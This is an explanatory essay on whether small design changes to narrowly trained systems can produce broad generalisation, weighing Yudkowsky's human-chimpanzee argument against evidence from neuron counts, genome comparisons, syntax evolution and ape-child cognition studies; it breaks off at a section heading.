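# Whether small design changes to narrowly trained systems can produce broad generalisation

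## The claim and the argument behind it

AI systems usually perform best on the tasks they were trained for. AI forecasters disagree about whether a minor design change could make such a system competent at a far wider range of tasks, including many it never met in training. The best-known argument that it could rests on human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, made it in September 2021, when he wrote that the fact that evolution came upon humans at all shows it is possible to "add a small design enhancement to something optimized across the chimpanzee domains" and get a mind that generalises far more widely. MIRI (2021) published the remark that November in a transcript of Yudkowsky's running comments on "Takeoff speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

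Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. Christiano expects it to be gradual, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, because AI slightly weaker than the most powerful kind should come first and already do a great deal. Yudkowsky objected that two nearly identical designs can differ enormously in what they achieve. His main example was chimpanzees, which he roughly estimated to have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment.

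### Earlier versions of the argument

Yudkowsky had drawn the comparison for years. In late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson debated, in blog posts they later collected into a book, whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Hanson thought the arrival of AI would resemble the agricultural or industrial revolution, with many people adding inventions over decades or centuries, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Yudkowsky's contributions included *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue between two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe and never seen an intelligent creature. The Skeptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with early humans, so if humans turn out to be good at trading ideas, chimpanzees will be 95% as good. The Believer answers that the returns on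 brain complexity might be discontinuous. He guesses that learning in childhood might compound, that a brain might become powerful enough to control itself, or that "a single missing gear" might separate walking from flying. He also allows that humans might have gone through many changes in sequence. One reader commented that the dialogue shows only that such a leap is possible, not that it is probable. Yudkowsky explained in the same discussion that he meant the dialogue mainly to keep people from dismissing an idea because it sounds absurd.

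A day later, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he attributed the gap between the two species to "a whole bag of design improvements". He guessed that one had led to another, and that modelling other minds, for instance, had improved the ability to model one's own. By 2021 he was writing of one small enhancement. The difference matters because a long chain of improvements, each useful only once the previous one is in place, is much weaker evidence that AI developers could get a comparable result from one minor change.

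The fullest version comes from Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on how much an intelligent system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He treats intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, or ways of processing information. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, he reasons, so if size were enough, humans would have evolved much sooner. At the same time, the gross anatomy of the brain hardly changed.

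Yudkowsky argues that so much ability came with so little new anatomy because natural selection is slow to build machinery whose parts depend on each other. A gene that helps only in the presence of another gene spreads only after the other has become common. In a population of *N* individuals, a mutation that raises the fitness of its bearers by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. For an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. A few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, which is enough for a few hundred such steps in sequence. Selection can also work on many independent changes at once, so the formula limits how many changes can build on one another but does little to limit the total number of altered genes.

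### Five premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans and chimpanzees differ little in design.
2. Natural selection shaped their ancestors on a narrow range of tasks.
3. Humans nonetheless master domains for which natural selection never shaped them.
4. The space of possible minds therefore contains small changes with broad effects.
5. AI developers are likely to hit on such a change, and its effect will be abrupt.

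In 2021, Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with a nuclear power plant. Building one takes nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and thermal engineering, and no creature evolved under selection for all of these. Natural selection had shaped the human brain for chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people, yet that brain was general enough to build a nuclear plant with the help of inventions that required no new brain. Since natural selection works by adding genes, and not too many of them, he concluded that there must be a way to gain ability in all those domains at once by adding a modest number of genes to something like a chimpanzee.

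The argument is vulnerable, however, because no individual builds a power plant alone. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty himself in 2013. Humans are more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, so any credit for nuclear technology that goes to population or writing cannot also go to the individual brain. He also offered a reply, which was that even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. On that view, better brains and better communication together produced nuclear technology, and neither would have been enough alone.

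### Existence, likelihood and speed

The fourth premise is only that such changes exist. One example is enough to establish this, just as one successful flight establishes that heavier-than-air machines can fly. It doesn't matter that hominids were not selected for their ability to build power plants. Yudkowsky hedged even here, writing that the history of hominids "tells us this or very strongly hints it". The premise leaves open how many such changes there are and whether any of them is close to the designs that AI developers use. A change that turns an ape's brain into a human one might do nothing for a machine built on other principles.

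The fifth premise adds a claim about likelihood and a claim about speed, and each needs its own evidence. Anyone who thinks the change is likely must think developers will find it before more laborious methods produce the same breadth. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also debated Yudkowsky in 2021, asks whether simple changes to chimpanzees would make them much better at accumulating culture. He separately asks whether humans will continually pursue all the simple yet powerful changes to their AIs. Christiano accepts that humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees but denies that we can infer much about AI from this, because developers select for usefulness and evolution did not.

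Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of speed is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces through further fission. The team drew out a control rod in short stages, and each time the neutron level rose and then settled. Drawing it out another twelve inches raised *k* to 1.0006. That small change took the reactor past the threshold of *k* = 1, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he does not intend this as an argument by analogy. He is right not to, because a mind has such a threshold only if each improvement leads to enough further improvement, and that is the point in dispute.

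A small change can also have broad effects that take years to appear, while developers enlarge the system and fix its faults. Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that some cognitive technology might develop more smoothly than hominid intelligence did, with weaker precursors having proportionally smaller effects, and that the training methods of the time were somewhat closer to this pattern than evolution was. A reader can therefore accept that small changes with broad effects exist, and even that developers will find one, but doubt that it will come as a shock.

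### The terms

Most of the AI systems in this debate are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. A network's output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights, in many small steps, so that the outputs score better on a chosen measure. Fine-tuning is a further, usually shorter, round of training that adapts a trained network to a particular use. Researchers compare systems by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems.

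A *small design change* is a change to a system's architecture (the layout of the network), learning rule or training procedure that is minor by a stated measure, such as lines of code, number of genes or share of the computation used in training. Whether a change counts as small can depend on the measure. Adding twenty lines to a long program is a small change in code, but a large one in computation if it makes every training run ten times longer. The same difficulty arises with the human brain, which is close to the chimpanzee's in layout but four times its size.

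*Narrow training* is optimisation on a limited set of tasks, whether by natural selection or a training algorithm. *Broad generalisation* is competence in domains that the system was not optimised for. A network trained only on chess has had narrow training, and it would show broad generalisation if it could also translate Latin and plan a delivery route. *Transfer* is a gain on one task from training on another, which is more modest and easier to measure. If the chess network learned draughts in half as many games as an untrained copy needed, that would be transfer, even if the network were useless at everything else.

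A *discontinuity* is an advance far larger than past progress predicts, and its size is measured in years of progress at the previous rate. If the best score on a benchmark has risen by two points a year for a decade and a new system then raises it by twenty, the jump equals ten years of progress.

A *general algorithm* is easy to confuse with a *general system*. A general algorithm is a learning method that people can train from scratch on many tasks. For example, the same program might be trained once on chess and once on Go. Each run produces a specialist, and the chess player cannot make a sensible move in Go. A general system is one trained system that can do many tasks. Humans have something of both. The genome resembles a general algorithm, since every child starts learning anew, while an adult is a general system who uses one brain for cooking, driving and algebra. An AI method that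 produces many specialists therefore matches only part of the human achievement.

### Grades of generalisation

The easiest kind of generalisation is handling new instances of a known task, as when a network trained to read handwritten digits reads digits written by someone whose handwriting it has not seen. Learning new tasks quickly is harder. A card player can pick up an unfamiliar game in a few hands, and some language models can work out a task from a few examples in the prompt with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The hardest kind is competence in a new domain without any training in it.

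Ngo, then at OpenAI, gave a related account in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, when Filan asked him what makes an intelligence general. One can look for the ability to cope with a wide range of environments, to learn from a couple of demonstrations, or to act coherently over weeks and months. Ngo thought these abilities were connected. A system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but when data are few, environments varied or tasks long, it has to get more out of less information.

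Where humans stand on this scale depends on what counts as training. If schooling counts, humans are mainly good at learning new tasks quickly, since nobody can run a reactor without years of study. If only natural selection counts, they are competent in domains they were never trained for. The third premise relies on the second reading, so an AI system that learns a new subject after a little extra training can fairly be compared to a human student, and it would be a mistake to demand that it manage without any.

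Ngo also distinguishes two ways of building AI, and the distinction bears directly on how likely the fifth premise is. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task. He compares this with electricity, a powerful and general technology for which engineers still had to design every appliance. The programs that played Go and the video games StarCraft and Dota around 2020 were built this way. In the generalisation-based approach, a system understands new tasks with little or no training on them because it reuses what it learned elsewhere. Ngo's example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word of a text. Without fine-tuning, it achieved the best results of its time on several other language tasks.

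He treats the two as ends of a spectrum, because how one divides up tasks is partly arbitrary. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, trained by playing against itself and then faced human opponents, who play differently. Playing itself and playing humans could be described as one task or two.

Ngo expected the task-based approach to make a lot of progress where data are plentiful, and to produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalisation-based approach could. He expected the reverse for the work of a chief executive. Setting a company's direction, hiring and writing speeches all depend on the wider state of the company and the world, and there are far too few chief executives to supply the billions of training steps that the learning methods of the time often needed. A system would have to learn its skills on tasks with plenty of data and then transfer them, much as people use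 thinking skills they developed in childhood on different problems. If he is right, developers have a strong reason to look for designs that generalise, though they may achieve generalisation without any particular trick. Ngo also told Filan that neural networks had improved for some seventy years mostly by using more computing power, with relatively few big changes of algorithm, which made it more plausible to him that general intelligence would need no great shift in method.

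A system can also handle a wide range of tasks without being deeply general. In 2021 Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3, the successor of GPT-2, and MuZero, a program that learned many Atari video games, covered a wider range than an animal at a similar stage of cognitive evolution would have, but he judged both to be less deeply general than a chimpanzee. A list of the tasks a system can attempt is therefore a poor guide to its generality unless it also shows how well the system does each task and how far each is from its training.

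### Five questions for each case

The argument from evolution is based on a single case. Developments in AI can serve as further cases if the same questions apply to them as to evolution.

1. **What changed, and how small was it?** The answer has to name the change and the measure by which it is small.
2. **How narrow was the training?** A system may have had one official task and still have met great variety within it, as people do who must outwit one another.
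3. **How broad was the result?** This covers the grade of generalisation, and whether the breadth belongs to a general algorithm or to one trained system.
4. **How sudden was it?** The advance needs a record of earlier progress to stand against, in years where possible.
5. **What else was needed?** More computing power, more data, a larger brain or several thousand years of accumulated knowledge may have done much of the work that a small change gets the credit for.

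## From ape to human: how much the brain and genome changed

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the premise that humans and chimpanzees differ little in design. Biologists can measure the difference in neurons, letters of DNA, genes or the time evolution took to produce it. Depending on the measure, the difference is about 1%, about 15% or a factor of three.

### Counting neurons

The human brain contains an average of 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry and process its signals. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. Chimpanzees have roughly 28 billion neurons, and a count in one hemisphere of a single animal implies about 7.4 billion in the cortex. Humans therefore have about three times as many neurons overall and a little over twice as many in the cortex.

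Counts of cortical neurons are rough. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, compares three studies of the human cortex whose average counts were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. In each study, the highest individual count was at least double the lowest. Two people may differ in cortical neurons by nearly as large a ratio as an average human and a chimpanzee, yet their abilities differ far less. Either the counts contain considerable error or the number of cortical neurons explains only part of the gap in ability between the species.

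Counting neurons became practical in the 2000s, when the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and a colleague began turning brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting a small sample. She found that rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so brain mass rises faster than the number of neurons. Among primates, neurons stay about the same size, and brain mass rises in proportion to their number. According to Azevedo (2009), a brain of 100 billion neurons would weigh over 45 kg and belong to an animal of 109 tons under the rodent rule. Under the primate rule, it would weigh 1.45 kg and belong to an animal of 73 kg, which is close to the human figures. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, describes the human brain as a "linearly scaled-up primate brain".

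The proportions inside the brain also fit the primate pattern. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* compares the number of neurons in the cortex with the number in the rest of the brain, excluding the cerebellum, and finds that the human ratio is as expected for a primate and not the highest among primates. Researchers disagree more about the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites an old measurement in which this region makes up nearly 30% of the human cortex and 17% of the chimpanzee cortex. But when Herculano-Houzel and others counted neurons in 2016, they found that the prefrontal share had not grown in human evolution. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) reported the total number of neurons as the hallmark of the human brain.

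These results support Yudkowsky's claim that the layout hardly changed. But he credited most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, and a brain that follows the primate pattern at three times the size gives no particular sign of them.

He doubted that size was enough because, if it were, humans would have evolved much sooner. But the energy that neurons need could also explain the delay. The brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy, as The Conversation's *Human intelligence* notes. Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, argues that this is normal energy use for a primate brain with so many neurons. Other apes may be unable to eat enough to run a larger brain, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors somehow got past this limit. If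 so, selection could have favoured bigger brains long before our ancestors could eat enough to run them.

Tripling the size of the brain is therefore a small change to its design, like tripling the size of a computer without altering its circuits. It needs no new parts, and the instructions for it could be short. But the larger brain needs three times the tissue and roughly three times the energy.

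### Elephants, whales and crows

The total number of neurons in a brain can't by itself explain human ability, because elephants have more neurons than people. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports neuron counts for one adult male African elephant. His brain weighed 4.6 kg and contained 257 billion neurons, both about three times the human figures. But 97.5% of those neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The team suggests that elephants need so many there to process signals from the trunk or from very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cortex had twice the mass of a human one but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number.

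The team concludes that ability tracks the number of neurons in the cortex rather than in the whole brain. The elephant result fits this well, and it tested the idea, because nobody knew the result beforehand. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel recalls predicting that the elephant's cortex might have as few as 3 billion neurons.

One study put the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale at about 37 billion neurons, more than twice the usual human figure. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that cortical neuron counts can rank species by intelligence. Counts for other whales and dolphins are often less direct. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* estimates most of its totals by multiplying the cortex's thickness, surface area and neuron density. An overestimate of 20% in each would make the total more than 70% too high.

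Crows and their relatives are the opposite case. A raven has about 2 billion neurons, less than a tenth of the chimpanzee's total, and about 1.2 billion of them are in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex. Yet *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* lists certain birds, along with elephants and whales, among the animals that independently evolved mental and social traits much like those of apes, including some grasp of abstract number, with fundamentally different brain architectures. How neurons connect and how far signals travel must matter too, and so must the limits of the animal's body, such as a whale's lack of hands.

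The number of neurons may still matter within a single type of brain. Chimpanzee and human brains share an architecture, so a threefold difference between them is more informative than one between human and elephant brains.

### How far the genomes differ

Human and chimpanzee DNA are each a string of about 3 billion chemical units, or letters. The familiar claim that they are nearly 99% identical comes from lining up corresponding stretches and counting the letters that differ. *Human and Chimpanzee* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025) cites studies that put the difference at 1.23% and 1.27%. Letters that one species has gained or lost add about 3% to the difference.

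A much larger figure became widely known in 2025. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, published essentially complete genomes for six ape species, including repetitive regions that earlier projects had left out. They found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either fails to line up with another ape's or lines up in a more complicated way than one-to-one. The Panda's Thumb, citing the paper's supplement, puts the total difference between humans and chimpanzees at 13.3% to 14.9%.

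The percentages differ depending on whether we count mutations or the letters they affect. The Panda's Thumb illustrates this with a stretch of 60 letters. The two species have a different letter at one position, and at another place the human version has nine letters that the chimpanzee version lacks. A single mutation can insert all nine letters, so counting mutations gives two differences in 60, or 3.3%. Counting every letter affected gives ten in 60, or 16.7%. Both figures are correct. Why Evolution Is True's *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025) lists several ways a few mutations can affect many letters. Some pieces of DNA spread copies of themselves through the genome, and other stretches are duplicated, flipped or moved to another chromosome.

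The larger figure is a poor guide to how much the design changed. By the same method, two chimpanzees can differ by 8.8% and two gorillas by 13.8%. Since two gorillas can differ about as much as a human and a chimpanzee do, this measure cannot isolate what makes humans unusual.

The smaller figure is not a much better guide to ability. A difference of 1.2% in 3 billion letters is about 36 million letters, most of which probably do nothing for the brain, but changing one letter in a stretch that controls other genes can alter the activity of many of them. Yudkowsky used the number of genes instead. Yoo and colleagues found that the apes have about 22,000 to 24,000 protein-coding genes, and that slightly more than 1,000, or around 5%, have been gained, duplicated or lost in comparison with humans. This measure is also imperfect, because it leaves out genes that both species have but use differently.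 Genome comparisons show that the total change was modest, but not whether the part that mattered for thinking took a few mutations or thousands.

### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Experiments with single genes come closer to an answer. Yoo and colleagues list several genes that biologists associate with the growth of the human frontal cortex, including SRGAP2C, ARHGAP11 and NOTCH2NL. These genes belong to families in which an ancestral gene was accidentally copied and the copy later changed.

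Researchers in Dresden inserted ARHGAP11B, a gene copy that humans have and chimpanzees lack, into mouse embryos. It increased the number of progenitor cells, which divide to produce neurons, and in some embryos the normally smooth cortex began to fold. A single changed letter in the copied gene causes its effect on these cells. In marmoset fetuses, the gene produced a larger and more folded cortex. Researchers studied NOTCH2NL in organoids, small clumps of developing brain tissue grown from stem cells. When they deleted the gene from human cells, the progenitors turned into neurons too early and the organoids stayed smaller.

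A slight change in timing could have such effects. If every progenitor divides in two once more before it starts to make neurons, the number of progenitors doubles. About 1.6 extra rounds would triple it. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* similarly proposes that small variations in gene regulation extended growth before birth and so enlarged the human brain within the existing primate plan.

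The experiments provide much less evidence about ability. The researchers ended the marmoset pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows how those animals would have behaved, and organoids have no behaviour to study. Adult mice with ARHGAP11B kept a larger cortex and showed more flexible memory, a modest improvement that falls far short of competence in a new domain. Karol Pál, who co-wrote the ape genome paper, said only that new genes "might partly be responsible" for human traits such as intelligence, in Penn State's *Complete genome sequences of six ape species unveiled* (2025). So far, experiments have shown that tiny genetic changes can cause large changes in the amount of brain tissue, but not that such a change can produce a general intelligence.

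### Skulls over three million years

Researchers estimate the brain size of extinct species from the volume inside their skulls. A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of about 400 cubic centimetres. The australopithecines, upright-walking relatives of humans who lived in Africa around 3 million years ago, had brains of about 450. *Homo erectus*, who appeared nearly 2 million years ago, ranged from about 600 to over 1,100, and people today average about 1,350.

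*Delegation to automaticity* describes a rapid increase in brain size that began about 2.4 million years ago. The increase was rapid only on the timescale of the fossil record. Growth from 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres in 3 million years means the brain doubled in size about every 1.9 million years on average. That is about a thousandth of one percent per 25-year generation, too little for any individual to notice.

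Brain growth did speed up. Yoo and colleagues date the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. If the common ancestor had a brain of about chimpanzee size, brains in the human line grew from 400 to 450 cubic centimetres in the first half of its separate history, then tripled in the second half. At the earlier percentage rate of growth, that tripling would have taken about 28 million years. This was a large departure from the previous trend, but the faster growth lasted a long time and passed through many intermediate sizes, so an observer would have had hundreds of thousands of years to revise a forecast.

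Feedback is one possible explanation for the acceleration. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* presents brain growth as the result of several cycles that reinforced each other, some within an individual's life and others across generations. This is much closer to the "whole bag of design improvements" that Yudkowsky described in 2008 than to the single enhancement described in 2021. However, skulls record only the brain's size and outer shape, so a sudden change in its wiring could have happened without any visible change in the skull.

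### One mutation for syntax

The linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky propose Merge as a change of this kind. Merge is an operation that combines two units of language into a set, which can then be combined with another unit. It combines "the" and "dog" into {the, dog}, then combines that set with "saw" to make {saw, {the, dog}}. Because each output can serve as a new input, there is no limit to the number of thoughts one can build.

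They argue that the innate core of language consists of little more than Merge, that only modern humans have it, and that a single mutation produced it by slightly rewiring the brain. Such a small change could have happened recently, and *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* reports that proponents place it between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, most likely around 80,000. They also hold that Merge first helped people to think, and only later to communicate. If they are right, this is an ideal example for Yudkowsky's argument, because one mutation gave an otherwise ape-like mind access to every subject people can put into words.

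Berwick and Chomsky also claimed that evolutionary reasoning supports the single mutation, because there was too little time for several to arise and spread. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020), de Boer, Thompson and colleagues grant all the other assumptions and test this claim. They separate the chance that a beneficial mutation of a given size (its fitness advantage *s*, as in Yudkowsky's calculation) occurs from the chance that it then spreads to everyone.

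A beneficial mutation with a large effect is more likely to spread than one with a small effect, but far less likely to arise. In a population of more than a few hundred, the formula de Boer and colleagues use for the probability that one new mutation spreads to everyone is close to 1 − e^(−2*s*/(2+*s*)), where *s* is the mutation's advantage. That is about 49% for a mutation that doubles the number of offspring (*s* = 1) and about 9% for one that increases it by a tenth (*s* = 0.1). Theory and some experiments suggest that the sizes of beneficial mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which mutations become rarer by the same factor with each equal increase in size. With the value that de Boer and colleagues use, the probability that a beneficial mutation has an advantage of at least *s* is e^(−30*s*). About one in twenty reaches *s* = 0.1, but only about one in ten trillion reaches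 *s* = 1.

The team then simulated evolution by adding up random improvements until the total advantage reached 1. Practically every run took several steps, and nearly every run included at least one fairly large step, with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4. The most likely history has a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects. Several mutations could spread at the same time, so they could fit within the short window.

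The exact odds are not very reliable, because the figure of 30 comes from a small set of measurements on viruses, which the team rounded in a direction that favours large mutations. A more basic limitation is that the calculation concerns fitness, whereas the dispute is about cognition. A mutation might have given its first bearer the whole of Merge but only a few percent more children, because there was not yet much use for it. Such a mutation would not be rare under this model. De Boer and colleagues show that evolutionary reasoning gives no special support to a single mutation for language, but they do not rule out that a small genetic change had a wide cognitive effect.

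Linguists also dispute whether Merge is a single thing. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, argue that an operation that is simple to state can still have a complicated evolutionary history, and they doubt there was a sudden leap in human behaviour for it to explain. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, replied that language as a whole must have evolved in many steps, but that combining two items into a set has no halfway form. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* objects that Merge bundles several properties that could have evolved separately, such as combining exactly two items at a time and applying the operation to its own output. The single mutation is a hypothesis that follows from one theory of grammar, and nobody has identified the gene.

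### More capacity or a new module

In 2024 the cognitive scientists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued that humans differ from other animals in how much information they can process and share between memory, attention and learning, and that no special module is needed to explain the difference. On their view, many experiments that seem to reveal a uniquely human faculty measure this general capacity instead. For example, an animal learning that a sequence of sounds must contain as many high notes as low ones has to keep a count in mind. If its memory holds only two items, it will fail on longer sequences and seem to lack the rule. A difference in the amount of capacity can therefore determine whether an animal can do a task at all.

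This fits the neuron counts well, since we would expect to find a larger brain of the same type. *The prefrontal cortex* also partly supports it. The paper reviews five decades of research and describes a continuum between monkeys and humans, in which both rely on the same elementary processes but humans have much stronger working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Archaeology suggests that people had the capacity long before they made full use of it. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) analyses sequences of marks made by early hunter-gatherers in Central Europe and estimates that producing them took roughly as much information capacity as producing the earliest forerunner of cuneiform writing, which appeared in Mesopotamia about 35,000 years later.

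Other researchers think that organisation matters more than quantity. The essay in *The Conversation* argues that cognitive circuitry, rather than brain size, drove the evolution of human intelligence. *Evolution of the human brain* points out that a brain's architecture and signal delays limit what it can process, so adding neurons without improving their connections would add less and less processing capacity. *The prefrontal cortex* itself reports that working memory occupies a different part of the region in humans than in monkeys, and that the area at the very front, which seems to support abstract thought, has expanded greatly. Berwick and Chomsky would say that memory, however large, is not enough to provide Merge.

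The capacity account also doesn't explain whales and crows well unless one adds something about how each brain uses its neurons. It is more plausible as an explanation of why humans differ from other apes than as a general law of intelligence. But cumulative culture, the knowledge that people build up over generations, could also explain that difference, because a slightly better learner in a group with much to teach might end up far ahead.

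If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, human evolution is evidence that making a suitable system bigger can greatly widen what it can do, which is a different lesson from the one Yudkowsky draws.

### Where the change was small

The human brain has the same parts as a chimpanzee's and follows the same scaling rules, so its plan changed little. Only a small share of single DNA letters differ, and fairly few genes were gained or lost. The number of neurons, the amount of brain tissue and the energy it uses changed substantially, and the change took a long time. The premise that humans and chimpanzees differ little in design is therefore true only if "design" means the plan and excludes the resources needed to carry it out.

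Yudkowsky's argument requires that a small change in brain design produced most of the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees. Comparing the two species cannot show whether it did, because any improvements in wiring during human evolution came together with a tripling in brain size. To separate the two effects, one would want an ape with a human-sized brain and none of the other human changes, or a human-like mind in a chimpanzee-sized brain, and no living species fits either description.

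## From ape to human: individual ability or accumulated culture

Humans and chimpanzees also differ in how much they learn from others. An engineer who designs a reactor has spent some twenty years learning physics and mathematics that thousands of people worked out. A young chimpanzee learns a few local habits from its group, such as how to crack nuts or fish for termites. If most of the breadth of human ability comes from this accumulated knowledge, comparing brains will not fully explain it.

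### Children and apes on the same tests

Comparing apes with children too young for school is one way to separate ability from learning. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) used this comparison to test two predictions. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, children should lead by a similar margin on every kind of task. The paper's cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans instead have a special talent for learning from other people and acquire their other skills through it. In that case, young children should lead on social tasks but not physical ones.

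Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 children aged two and a half from a German city. Each participant did 16 tasks, which took a total of three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, or using a stick to reach a reward. The other six were social, such as copying the solution to a puzzle or working out what someone was trying and failing to do. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

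| Type of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, while the children scored about twice as high as either ape on the social ones. This is what the cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts. However, results on some of the physical tasks differed widely. Chimpanzees succeeded with the stick 74% of the time and children only 23%, but children were better at inferring where a reward was from the noise it made (85% against 61%). Herrmann and colleagues concede that children may be better at understanding hidden causes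 in general, including other people's intentions. In that case, the human advantage would not be specifically social.

Much of the social gap also comes from a single scale, social learning, which had only three trials per participant. Without it, the children's lead over chimpanzees would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20.

The tests may be poor at ranking species by general ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than chimpanzees, did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar result for ravens. A tie between children and chimpanzees is weaker evidence of similar general ability if monkeys and ravens also score about the same as chimpanzees.

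The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and had most of their development ahead of them. Adult humans are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, and a test at that age cannot show how much of the children's later progress comes from teaching and how much from the brain's own growth.

### Different upbringings

The psychologists David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins object that the children and apes in such studies differ in much more than species. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017), they compare the research to early intelligence tests that ranked immigrants by their knowledge of American customs. They find that Herrmann and colleagues did not match the groups on testing environment, relevant experience, recruitment, procedure or age. The children had grown up in families where people pointed at things every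 day. Most apes in this research grew up in institutions with far less of this experience, but still had to interpret human gestures.

Two cases support the objection. In other researchers' earlier comparison, children were better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. But Leavens found that the two apes raised in human cultural environments, a chimpanzee and an orangutan, did about as well as the children. In another study, researchers placed toys out of infants' reach, less than 2 metres away, and food 6 metres from apes. About half the infants pointed from where they were, but all ten apes moved closer before gesturing. When Leavens and colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at distances like those used with the infants, about half signalled without moving closer.

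Some of the criticisms apply less than others to the 2007 experiment. Leavens and colleagues say the apes were in cages and the children were not, but Herrmann and colleagues describe testing the apes in a familiar room, and the children also sat behind a Plexiglas window. The apes had close contact with human carers, and their boldness with new people and objects did not correlate with their social scores. But the apes and children still had different upbringings, so the experiment cannot show that humans inherit a special social talent. A childhood spent among people who point, talk and demonstrate could produce much of the gap.

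But if apes raised like children perform more like children, then what individuals learn from those around them explains more of the difference between the species. The objection therefore doesn't favour the view that humans are simply cleverer as individuals.

### Knowledge that builds up

Many animals have culture in the sense of habits they learn from each other. Researchers have recorded 39 traditions that are common in some chimpanzee communities and absent from others, including ways of using tools, grooming and courting. Cumulative culture produces things that no individual could invent from scratch, such as satellites, whereas a chimpanzee might discover alone how to crack a nut with a stone.

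*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) describes the growth of cumulative culture in the archaeological record. Human relatives were using stone flakes by about 3.4 million years ago and making symmetrical hand axes by 1.8 million years ago. Wooden spears, some perhaps with flint flakes set into them, appeared around 300,000 years ago. Toolkits became much more elaborate between 45,000 and 35,000 years ago, and farming and industry came later.

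The last part of this record is good evidence for culture. People 40,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but no writing, metal or machines, so the growth in human powers since then must be mostly cultural. *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers were presumably as intelligent as the locals, but they did not know how to find and prepare food there.

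### How better copying makes knowledge last

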